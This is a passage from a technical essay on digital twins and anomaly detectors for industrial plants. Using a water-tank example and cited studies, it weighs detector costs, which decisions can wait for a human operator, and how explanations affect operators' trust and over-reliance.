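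An owner who had to choose between the published settings could compare costs. On HAI, the isolation forest raised 308 more false alarms than the twin and had a 0.414 higher chance of detecting an attack. If one attack occurred over a period with those numbers of false alarms, the extra alarms would be worth it when a missed attack cost more than

308 / 0.414 ≈ 744

times as much as a false alarm. At ten minutes per false alarm, that is 124 hours of work, which could easily be less than the cost of a flooded building. The noisier detector might then be the better choice, provided that staff really did investigate every alarm. The autoencoder is harder to justify, since its further 395 false alarms added only 0.020 to the recall.

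Detection delay also matters because each step of delay leaves a person less time to review the alarm. The twin took 77 steps on average to detect an attack on HAI, and between 33 and 149 in individual files.

### What rules cost to write

A learned detector needs data and computing time, while a rule-based twin needs engineers who know the plant. Kampourakis and colleagues argue that the work of writing rules grows with the number of equipment types rather than the number of sensors, because engineers can write one rule for a tank with a valve and reuse it. Engineers can also take many rules from piping diagrams, controller code and existing alarm settings. Kampourakis and colleagues do not say how many hours their own rules took.

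Reuse does not remove all the work. In a plant with 40 tanks, one mass-balance rule would cover them all, but somebody would still have to enter each tank's floor area correctly and match the tank with the right flow meters. Holmes and colleagues report a similar burden for ontologies, which often require expert knowledge and manual data entry.

Rules also cover only what their writers anticipated. Those in *Detect First, Explain Later* mostly concern local relations, such as one valve and one flow, so an attack that spreads small deviations across distant parts of the plant could satisfy every rule. A learned detector might find it. However, an attacker can't corrupt a written rule by slipping attacks into the training data, although contaminated data could still distort a threshold calibrated on it.

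Rudin's experience with the grid suggests another benefit of building interpretable detectors. When a rule raises a false alarm, engineers can see which relation failed and correct the rule or the data behind it. Most comparisons of detectors don't measure this benefit because they score each detector once on a fixed dataset. For example, engineers might have used the 21 false alarms on BATADAL to find which of the HAI rules needed changing.

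### From benchmarks to a working plant

Benchmark attacks can be too easy to detect. Kus and colleagues tested three learned detectors on data from a gas pipeline with 35 types of attack in seven categories. Two of the attacks that sent false pressure readings used values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, which a simple range limit would catch. A third sent plausible values such as 7.52, and all three detectors caught far fewer of these when they had not seen that attack in training. A range limit would miss these values too, but a rule relating pressure to the pump and valve might catch them.

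Precision barely changed when Kus and colleagues left attacks out of the training data, even where a random forest's recall fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. Reporting only precision would therefore have hidden the drop in recall. To test other published detectors, the researchers also requested the code for four recent papers. They received one reply, a refusal, and could not reproduce the reported results when they rebuilt the detectors themselves.

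Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes further problems that researchers at RWTH Aachen University found. Some detectors first convert continuous readings into labels such as "low" and "high", and the best conversion method depended on whether the researchers measured accuracy, recall or timing. The researchers also tried a language model as the detector on SWaT data. Covering the whole plant took more memory than a 96 GB machine had, and on most of the smaller sections the model raised alarms almost constantly, with no way to tell why.

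Even a harmless equipment change can disrupt a detector. The Aachen simulation replaced cables with radio but left the process unchanged. The variation in message timing rose from under half a millisecond to more than 1.4 milliseconds when the radio channel was disturbed, enough to cause false alarms in detectors that rely on regular timing. A mass balance would not react to these small delays, but replacing a pump or enlarging a tank would cause problems for it.

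Benchmarks also contain far more attacks than a plant is likely to suffer. In the SWaT data that Ozbek and colleagues used, 12% of readings belonged to attacks. Their figures for principal components imply a precision of about 98.6% and a false-positive rate of about 0.14%. If attacks took up only 53 minutes a year, or 0.01% of the time, the same detector's precision would be

(0.0001 × 0.692) / (0.0001 × 0.692 + 0.9999 × 0.00135) ≈ 5%.

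An owner can measure false alarms by running several detectors alongside the plant for a few months without letting them act. Such a trial would probably contain no real attacks, so to measure recall the owner would have to stage attacks, including some that the engineers who wrote the rules did not know about in advance.

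## Automation: which decisions can wait for a person

A detector being tested alongside a plant can't harm it, because people still decide what to do about its alarms. Once a program takes over some of those decisions, it may act before anyone has read an explanation. Whether it needs to depends mostly on how soon the harm it is meant to prevent would occur.

### Four stages of automation

Automation, as the share of work done without a person, can be expressed as a single percentage, but that doesn't show which work the person has given up. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages. On the invented tank, they would be:

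1. Gathering data: the meters and the level gauge send their readings.
2. Analysing the data: the twin predicts the level, the detector raises an alarm, and a person or program looks for the cause.
3. Choosing a response: close the inlet, throttle it or leave it alone.
4. Carrying out the response: the valve moves.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A digital shadow can support the first three stages. For example, it could display the advice "throttle the inlet", but a person would still have to pass the command on. With a return path from the twin to the plant, the system can carry out the action it selects. Eckhart and colleagues distinguish grades of feedback, from manual to autonomous, by how much of the last two stages they automate.

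*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task with different stages automated. They benefited most when a program carried out the actions, but only while it was working. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Having a program select the option reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the program generated options together than when either did so alone. This is a concern for designs in which the twin and the operator suggest responses jointly, although an operator who only approves or rejects a proposal is doing a different task.

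Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier commentary that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research done in settings closer to real control rooms. It is therefore safer to use the four stages to describe a design than to predict how well operators will cope with it.

### The time budget

A person can make a decision only if there is time for it:

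slack = time to harm − detection delay − (time to read + time to check + time to act).

If the slack is negative, the harm happens before a person can prevent it. The alarm comes 2 minutes after the start and the tank overflows after 10, which leaves 8 minutes. Suppose the operator needs 1 minute to read the alarm and its explanation, 4 to walk to the tank and look inside, and 1 to close the valve. The slack is then 8 − 6 = 2 minutes, so this decision can wait for a person who starts reading within 2 minutes of the alarm.

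The detector's settings also affect how much time the operator has to respond. Each 0.10 m added to the alarm limit leaves the operator one minute less, so a limit of 0.40 m leaves no spare time. A low limit causes more false alarms, which also take up the operator's time. The hypothetical detector raises about 7 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they take up 72 minutes, so there is a 5% chance that the operator is busy with one when a real alarm arrives. With twenty such detectors, false alarms would take up all 24 hours.

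An explanation increases the slack if it shortens the check. If it pointed the operator to a second level gauge on the same screen, a glance could replace the 4-minute walk. A page of text that took 3 minutes to read would use up most of the time saved.

The response can also give the operator more time. If a program throttled the inlet to match the outflow as soon as the alarm went off, the operator would have at least 20 minutes to find the cause, whichever of the four it was. If nothing was wrong, the level would stay where it was until somebody opened the inlet again. Throttling is therefore a good candidate for automation, and the diagnosis can be left to a person.

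Other processes leave no time for a person to intervene. In a hypothetical example, an attacker shuts a valve in a pipe while the pump keeps running. The pressure rises from 6 bar by 2 bar a second, and the pipe bursts at 16 bar, after 5 seconds. If detection takes 1 second, the operator has 4 seconds left. An operator who needed 10 seconds to read a one-sentence explanation and press the stop button would be 6 seconds late. Leaving out the explanation would hardly help, since noticing the alarm could itself take 4 seconds.

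Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew the same distinction. Manual shutdown can work if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

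The automatic response doesn't have to involve the twin. A spring-loaded relief valve set to open at 12 bar would protect the pipe without using any data, so an attacker could not affect it with forged readings. Even an accurate twin would be too slow to help here if it updated only every 5 seconds.

### When nobody can read the explanation in time

Explanations can still help before and after an automatic response. Beforehand, engineers have to decide what the program may do, on what evidence and for how long. They can't set sensible limits without knowing what triggers the detector, so they need a global explanation of it.

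The throttling program shows why limits are necessary. It reduces the inflow to match the outflow reading, so an attacker who forged an outflow of zero could make it close the inlet completely. Engineers could prevent this by fitting a stop that always lets through at least 0.02 cubic metres a second, and by making the program hand control back after 15 minutes. If customers were drawing 0.03 and there was no leak, a deceived program could then lower the water by at most

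(0.03 − 0.02) × 900 / 10 = 0.9 m.

A tank that started at 2.0 m would still hold 1.1 m. This protection works even if the program fails to find the right cause and nobody understands its reasons at the time.

After the event, an operator needs to know what the program did and why. In the pipe example, a program might stop the pump within a second, but the decision to restart it could wait as long as customers had water in storage. An operator who restarted it without learning that the valve was shut would have another 5 seconds before the pipe burst. The operator therefore needs a record of the readings, the prediction, the condition that triggered the response and the command sent, stored where the attacker can't rewrite it.

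Reopening a valve takes a minute, but nobody can recall water dosed with too much chemical once it has reached people's homes. The case for letting a program act alone is stronger when its action is easy to reverse, or when waiting would cause harm that is permanent and greater than the harm from acting.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Even if the operator has enough time, automation may have made it harder to use that time well. The psychologist Bainbridge argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Operators then mostly watch for failures and take over when they occur. Both tasks are difficult, and operators who do little else get little practice for them.

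Bainbridge's argument rests partly on how skills fade. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, whereas an inexperienced one tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. An experienced operator who has only monitored for long enough may perform like an inexperienced one, and will have to take over just when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of her time, and she doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

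Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge reported that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to the tank by an alarm has 8 minutes in total. An explanation can give that person the relevant readings, but it's a poor substitute for having followed the process all morning.

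Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a controller keeps the tank's level steady by opening the inlet further, a growing leak will not affect the level until the valve is fully open. A twin can help because its mass balance would show more water going in than coming out long before the level fell.

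Bainbridge argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even if that is not the most efficient way. This would be a trade-off between automation and human understanding, but only for decisions that someone has to check as they are made. A program can stop the pump in a second, and a person can check the decision afterwards.

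Some of the evidence against her argument is in her own paper. She cited a study in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Automation can therefore free people to think, at least when they would otherwise have too much to do. The 30-person experiment supports her argument about recovery from failure, but automating the selection of options also improved people's awareness of the situation.

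According to *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, the ironies persist even though technology has become faster and more reliable. The paper adds a new one from cloud computing, where cheap resources can make systems less dependable because developers bypass company procedures. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls variation in human performance an indispensable asset, disputing the assumption that it is a liability to be controlled. For example, an operator might discover the forgery by looking into the tank when no procedure required it.

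Ordinary manual work gives operators practice at running the tank by hand, which they would need to do if they had to disconnect a compromised controller. They would still get little practice at handling the attack itself, because attacks are rare in manually run plants too.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator. A plant with a digital twin could use a disconnected copy of the twin as the simulator. She also noted that operators gain experience from frequent alarms, so the most successful automation, which raises few alarms, may require the greatest investment in training. False alarms are a poor substitute for this training because people mostly learn from them to dismiss alarms.

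### Trying a response on the twin

A middle course is to test a response on the twin before applying it to the plant. Weinberg (2024), in *The Role and Applications of Airport Digital Twin in Cyberattack Protection*, proposes this for airports. Developers would copy an affected system into the twin, try a software fix there, and check that it did not lock out authorised users or introduce new flaws. Even if testing on the twin is risk-free, as Weinberg says, applying the result to the real system still carries risk. Weinberg also says that synchronizing the twin with live data ensures its accuracy, but the twin would copy any forged readings in that data.

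In the tank example, a trial's result depends on which cause the twin simulates. If the twin ran only one trial of each response, it would probably treat the flow readings as correct and simulate no leak. It would then report the results that apply if the level reading was forged, including that throttling was safe indefinitely. If the tank was actually leaking, it would be dry 20 minutes later. If the cause was a wrong parameter in the twin, the error that set off the false alarm would also make the trial unreliable.

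A more careful program would simulate every response under every known cause and choose the one with the best worst case. In the worst case, closing the inlet leaves 7 minutes, doing nothing leaves 8 and throttling leaves 20, so the program would throttle. It could do so without a diagnosis, and could explain briefly that throttling leaves at least 20 minutes whichever of these causes is the true one. The method's weakness is its reliance on the list of causes. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate unknown faults, and that engineers may not know how a plant would behave in a fault they can foresee but have never experienced. An attacker who controlled the twin could also make a harmful response look safe.

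The twin only has to be accurate until a person can take over. Suppose the true inflow is 5% higher than the meter shows. Throttling the inflow until the meter reads 0.03 cubic metres a second would then let in 0.0315, and the level would rise by 0.009 m a minute. From 2.24 m, it would take about 107 minutes to reach the rim. The error would hardly matter if an operator were due in 10 minutes, but it would matter a great deal if the program had to manage alone all night.

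Trials also take time. Testing three responses against four causes takes 12 trials. If they ran one after another and each took a minute, the tank would overflow before they finished. A model of one tank would need only a fraction of a second, but a detailed model of a whole plant might be much slower. For the pipe, engineers would have to run the trials in advance and store the chosen response.

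### Analysts using language models

Recent field evidence on how people divide work with AI comes mainly from security operations centres, not plant control rooms. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, typically what a command found in an investigation did. Requests for help with writing made up 22%, and 11% were about code and similar material. Three-quarters of the conversations with more than one query had only two or three.

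Daily use rose from fewer than 10 queries in the first months to over 30 in early 2024, but it varied widely among the 45 analysts, all of whom had volunteered. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 were light users.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. In terms of the four stages, the analysts automated part of the analysis but not the choice of response or its execution. But the setup made any other result unlikely, because the model had no access to the company's internal systems and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. It could neither investigate an alert by itself nor respond to one. The study therefore can't show whether analysts would hand over more decisions to a system that could carry them out.

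It also doesn't show whether the model helped them decide correctly, because the researchers categorised the queries but did not score the answers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, notes that such usage figures do not directly measure the quality or accuracy of investigations. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a follow-up that will use two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' own experiences.

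The same survey lists a 2023 system, HuntGPT, that combined a learned detector, explanations and a language model, and reduced investigation time by 37%. If the tank operator's 5 minutes of reading and checking fell by as much, the slack would almost double, from 2 minutes to nearly 4, though walking to the tank would take just as long. But the evaluation was small and used a public dataset of network traffic.

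One earlier study supports keeping a person involved when there is time. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes the study, which involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by a language model often omitted critical details or contained factual errors, while those that analysts and the model wrote together could reduce effort and were more readable and consistent. According to *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), studies consistently find that practitioners see AI as an aid rather than an autonomous system. Those findings concern practitioners' views and don't establish which arrangement protects a plant better.

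### Granting autonomy by tier

Some designers want to decide in advance how much a program may do alone for each kind of task. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous. Each level has a role for people and a trust threshold that depends on the task. The level can change with the task's complexity and risk, so a program might sort routine alerts by itself but need approval to isolate a critical machine. Sarker, who proposed CyberAIT with Janicke and Mohsin, also co-wrote this paper.

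The team illustrated the framework with a language-model assistant in a simulated operations centre and reported less alert fatigue and better coordination. A simulation can show that the arrangement is workable, but in a real centre analysts have other duties and attackers don't follow an exercise plan.

Trust thresholds alone can't determine whether a program or a person should make a decision. Suppose a program has not earned enough trust to stop the pump in the pipe example. Under a rule based only on trust, the decision would go to a person, who would act 6 seconds too late. The owner would need a relief valve or some other protection that relied on neither the program nor a person. In the tank example, even if a program deserved a high level of trust, the owner could still let the operator make the diagnosis, because throttling leaves time for it.

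Mohsin and colleagues justify more automation partly by the speed of attacks, which they say often outpace human response. They also cite a global study in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them because of overload. Without automation, the ignored alerts get no response, which strengthens the case for automating even where a careful analyst would do better than a program.

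They also cite an IBM report in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a data breach and 73 more to contain it. Faster detection would shorten the 204 days, and it doesn't require letting a program act alone. Cutting an approval from ten minutes to one second would make no noticeable difference to that time.

Automation may help an intruder get into the network sooner, but once the level reading is forged, the inflow and the size of the tank still determine when it overflows. Several attacks at once may be the greater danger. If three such tanks were under attack, an operator who spent 6 minutes on each would save only the first. If a program throttled all three inlets when the alarm sounded, the operator would have at least 20 minutes to do 18 minutes of work.

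## Trust: when relying on the detector is justified

Having time to review alarms helps only if the operator acts on the true ones and rejects the false ones. Designers often hope explanations will help by building trust. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lists trust among the main benefits of explaining what an autonomous system does, but it also lists over-trust and complacency among the risks of working with automation.

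### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. An operator who trusts the detector may still look into the tank because the rules require it, and one who distrusts it may close the inlet anyway because there is no time to check. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers often treat reliance as a consequence of trust, but that reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own judgement and on how hard the task is. Answers to a trust questionnaire are therefore weak evidence of how people will act. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), an intrusion-detection study with 15 participants, collected such self-reports and left measures of behaviour to future work.

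In their review *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in an automated system and the system's capabilities, an idea they credit to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). On this view, designers should try to match trust to the system's capabilities rather than simply increase it, because people with too much trust rely on the system when it fails and those with too little ignore it when it works.

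Low trust can be appropriate. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) describes operators who trusted a model less because they often noticed that its predictions did not match the actual condition of the batteries it represented. The review suggests that they may not have known the model's limitations, but if the predictions were wrong, trusting them less was sensible.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes tasks in which people decide case by case whether to use a system's advice from tasks in which they have to trust the system as a whole. The program that stops the pump before the pipe bursts is of the latter kind, since nobody can review its decision in time. The tank operator can judge each alarm, and needs more than a correct idea of how often the detector is right. Someone who knew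 that 70% of alarms were real, and therefore acted on a random 70% of them, would be right only

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time. Calibrated reliance means accepting the detector's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so the operator needs some way to tell these cases apart.

### How more trust can mean worse decisions

In this invented case, a detector raises 100 alarms, of which 70 are real. The same operator handles them with and without persuasive explanations.

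| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms acted on | 60 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| False alarms acted on | 15 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| All alarms acted on | 75 | 96 |
| Right decisions | 60 + 15 = 75 | 68 + 2 = 70 |

With explanations, the operator relied on the detector more but made fewer right decisions. The operator made 70 right decisions with them, the same number as acting on every alarm without reading anything would give. Without explanations, the operator acted on 86% of the real alarms and 50% of the false ones. With them, the operator acted on 97% of the real alarms and 93% of the false ones, so the response barely depended on whether the alarm was real.

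Counting right decisions gives all errors equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad. The explanations lead the operator to deal with 8 more real alarms and make 13 more needless responses. The explanations are worth having if ignoring a real alarm does more than 13/8, or about 1.6, times as much harm as a needless response, which could easily be true when a tank is about to overflow.

However, most plants would have a much smaller share of real alarms. If one alarm in 100 were real and the operator responded to the same percentages of real and false alarms as before, the explanations would cause about 43 more needless responses per 100 alarms and make the operator 11 percentage points more likely to deal with the real one. For the explanations to do more good than harm, missing a real alarm would then have to be about 375 times as harmful as responding needlessly.

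More generally, acting on an alarm is justified when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, M is the cost of ignoring a real alarm and F is the cost of responding to a false one. A useful explanation raises the operator's estimate of p for real alarms and lowers it for false ones. One that raises it for both is only persuasive.

### Experiments with security analysts

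*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few empirical studies have examined how such signals affect security analysts' decisions. The largest one cited in this report comes from Microsoft, which was testing its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts each classify 25 emails as malicious or harmless. A control group worked without AI. A second group saw an AI agent's verdicts and could open a text file with its reasons. A third group received the emails sorted so that those the agent had judged malicious came first, but did not know about the agent.

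The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible justification. The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

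The differences for "malicious" verdicts were not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts did not accept them without question. But when the agent wrongly labeled an email "harmless", analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. They had been told that about 5% of its "harmless" verdicts were wrong.

The advice still made analysts more accurate on average. If the agent called 100 emails harmless and was right about 95 of them, analysts who saw its verdict would raise about 20 fewer false alarms than the control group but miss about 1.5 more threats. That is a net benefit unless a missed threat is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. Bono's payment scheme gave analysts four times as many points for catching a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one, but the ratio could be far higher in a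 plant.

The trial can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the verdicts, because the same group received both. Analysts may have relied on the verdict without opening the file. Bono recommends that analysts stop reviewing emails the agent has cleared, since most of the time saved came from those emails. Plant operators already work this way when a detector raises no alarm. But if they also skipped alarms that a second program had dismissed, nobody would catch that program's mistakes. In this trial, the control group caught 83% of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared.

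*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared giving people explanations with giving them none. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as bank transactions and loan applications. They saw a model's risk score, either alone or with one of eight versions of SHAP, which differed mainly in the baseline used. No version detectably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a participant reporting greater confidence by about half.

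For several versions, the study could not rule out a modest increase in accuracy, say from 80% to 85%. It gives better evidence against choosing explanations by their technical scores, since measures such as faithfulness did not predict which explanations people found clear.

### A drone intrusion test

Explanations did improve accuracy in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 57 people with some experience of AI saw the same 20 alerts from a detector that monitors drones. The detector was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the detector's verdicts. Another also had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs, and a third could ask a language model about the same material.

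| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct first judgements kept when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Accepting every verdict would have scored 70%, so the chat group barely beat blind agreement and the dashboard group did only slightly better. Participants rated the chat as a little more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), although their decisions with it were slightly worse. Nguyen and colleagues warn that fluent answers may make people less likely to check the evidence.

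The last row, which makes both interfaces look harmful, covers only cases in which a participant first judged correctly and the detector then disagreed. If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, we can also use average agreement and accuracy to calculate how often they accepted right and wrong verdicts. By this calculation, people with the verdict alone accepted 76% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones. The dashboard raised acceptance of right verdicts to 93% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 70%. The chat raised the two rates to 93% and 80%.

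On these figures, the dashboard improved decisions. Both results can be true if the dashboard led some people to abandon correct judgements and helped others notice mistakes they had at first accepted. With 19 people in each group, the difference between the dashboard and the chat could easily be due to chance. The reported significance test results look too strong for so few people with such varied scores, so the averages are more useful evidence.

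### How far the results apply to plant operators

Researchers had found signs of over-reliance well before these studies. Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, along with two later analyses of many experiments. One covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The other found that AI assistance improved performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

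Mishra and colleagues also asked 240 online participants to judge the prices of used cars. An AI gave advice based on photographs and technical specifications, and some participants also saw what it had concluded from each source. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, but participants who saw them agree followed it more often. Seeing them disagree did not change participants' decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, mainly because people followed the advice more, but did not help them overrule it when it was wrong.

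The same misunderstanding could occur in a control room, although plant operators differ from used-car buyers. If a screen showed that the twin and a separate network monitor had both classified the plant's state as normal, an operator might take this as confirmation even if both relied on the same forged reading.

Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance. Bono's participants were working analysts, and in the fraud study the professionals were faster on typical cases but not detectably more accurate than the others. Plant operators differ in more important ways, because they know one process well and can often check it physically, while participants in most of these experiments had only the material on the screen.

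An operator's ability to check the detector's output may matter more than their expertise. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This favours explanations that point the operator to a quick check, such as reading a second level gauge, over attributions that only name a suspect instrument.

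The proportion of false alarms also limits what the experiments can show. The drone detector was wrong on 30% of its alerts, and Bono's agent was wrong on two emails in 25. An operator who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may start with too little trust, and a persuasive explanation could then help.

Experiments in simulated control rooms come closer to the operator's task. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with or without an AI that recommended actions. They report that the AI reduced perceived workload and improved situational awareness. However, operators who feel better informed do not necessarily make better decisions when the AI's advice is wrong.

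Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used the same kind of plant with 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups. Each group had one more aid than the last: filtered alarms, then on-screen procedures, then AI advice. In the hardest scenario, they had to keep the reactor running for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. This design separates the effect of AI advice from the effect of a better screen. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would have to add a group given the same advice without reasons, and make some of the advice wrong.

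### Remedies and what they cost in time

The tank operator has 2 minutes to spare after reading, checking and acting, so a remedy for over-reliance has to be quick. Showing the detector's uncertainty is one of the quickest. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI's security recommendations. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged four alerts with each type of explanation.

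| Explanation | Right decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short text | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional text | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Participants made the worst decisions with the confidence bar alone, and 42% said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. Adding expandable text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and took less than a second more on average. Counterfactuals were slower and more tiring. Rajhans did not test a version without explanations, so it is unclear whether any of them worked better than the recommendation alone. Four alerts per person is also a small sample for each type.

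A detector's confidence figures also have to be accurate. About 90% of the alarms it raises with 90% confidence should be real. A detector can meet that standard on past data and fail it when an attacker does something new. Nguyen and colleagues included confident mistakes among their alerts so that participants could not judge them by confidence alone.

Another remedy, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own judgement before showing the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study with 373 participants in which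 three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

If the tank operator needed 1 minute to state a judgement first, that would use up half of the spare time. Seven false alarms a day would add only 7 minutes of work, so the extra step is a small burden except in an emergency. A designer could drop the requirement when the twin predicts an overflow within a few minutes, but an attacker who could influence that prediction could then choose when the operator skips the step.

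A system can also present evidence without recommending an answer. The assistant ContextBuddy suggests which data to look at for an alert and shows the evidence for and against each type of attack. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (*ContextBuddy*, 2025) tested it on 13 people who were not security experts and report that accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. This is the only remedy here that appears to save time, but the study was small, and the gain may have come from the suggestions about what to look at rather than from withholding a verdict.

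Explaining only doubtful cases would save reading time on the others. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) makes the related proposal of giving supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that users would wrongly ignore advice less often without an equal rise in over-reliance. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing what the AI concluded from each source only when the sources conflict, and stating what the conflict means for reliability.

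Both ideas require the system to recognize which cases need an explanation. Five minutes into the tank example with the forged level, the gap is 0.50 m, well above the 0.20 m limit. The detector's confidence that something is abnormal could be so high that the system skips the explanation, even though the cause is still unknown. The system should therefore consider uncertainty about the cause, as well as about the alarm, when deciding whether to explain.

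The time saved may be small anyway. In the fraud study, explanations lengthened the median review by 0 to 16%, depending on the version.

### Whether the twin deserves trust

All these remedies depend on a sound model and accurate readings. An error in the twin can make even a clear and faithful explanation wrong.

Suppose builders have added a partition that reduces the tank's floor area from 10 to 8 square metres, and nobody has updated the twin. With the usual flows, the water rises by 0.15 m a minute, but the twin predicts 0.12 m. The gap reaches the limit after 6 minutes and 40 seconds. By then the sensor correctly reports 3.0 m, while the twin predicts 2.8 m. If the explanation wrongly identified the sensor as faulty, the operator would expect an overflow in 3 minutes and 20 seconds, when it was really 1 minute and 20 seconds away.

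An attacker can remove both the alarm and its explanation. In the original example, the water rises by 0.12 m a minute and the forged sensor reports 0.02 m. If the attacker also forged the inflow as 0.033 cubic metres a second, the mass balance would agree with the false level. The attacker could achieve the same effect without changing the inflow reading by changing the floor area in the twin from 10 to 60 square metres, because the twin would then predict a rise of 0.02 m a minute. An operator who asked for an explanation would be told, correctly, that the prediction matched the reading.

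Two recent reviews divide the trustworthiness of a twin differently. In *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026) start from dependability, an engineering concept that includes availability, reliability, safety, integrity, maintainability and confidentiality. They group the threats to it into seven challenges: cyber security, privacy, governance, resilience, reliability, ethical AI and human factors. They also distinguish obligations that apply to every twin from those that depend on how it is used. For example, a twin good enough for planning next month's maintenance may not be good enough to close a valve.

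*Toward Trustworthy Digital Twinning* (2025) divides a twin into five layers (asset, synchronization, data, application and integration) and links problems such as inaccurate models and late data to the layers where they arise. It also considers the problems that appear when many twins work together and the assurances that different stakeholders need. According to this review, most research has concentrated on security and privacy, which are necessary but not sufficient for trust. The partition in the tank supports that view, because the twin would have the wrong floor area even if no attacker had ever touched it.

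The division into layers is probably more useful to an engineer investigating a bad explanation, because it suggests where to look. Lam and colleagues' division is more useful for choosing safeguards, because they match seven groups of remedies to the challenges. Their table lists explainable AI as a direct remedy for opaque models and misinterpreted outputs, but not for lost or out-of-date data or impersonation of the twin.

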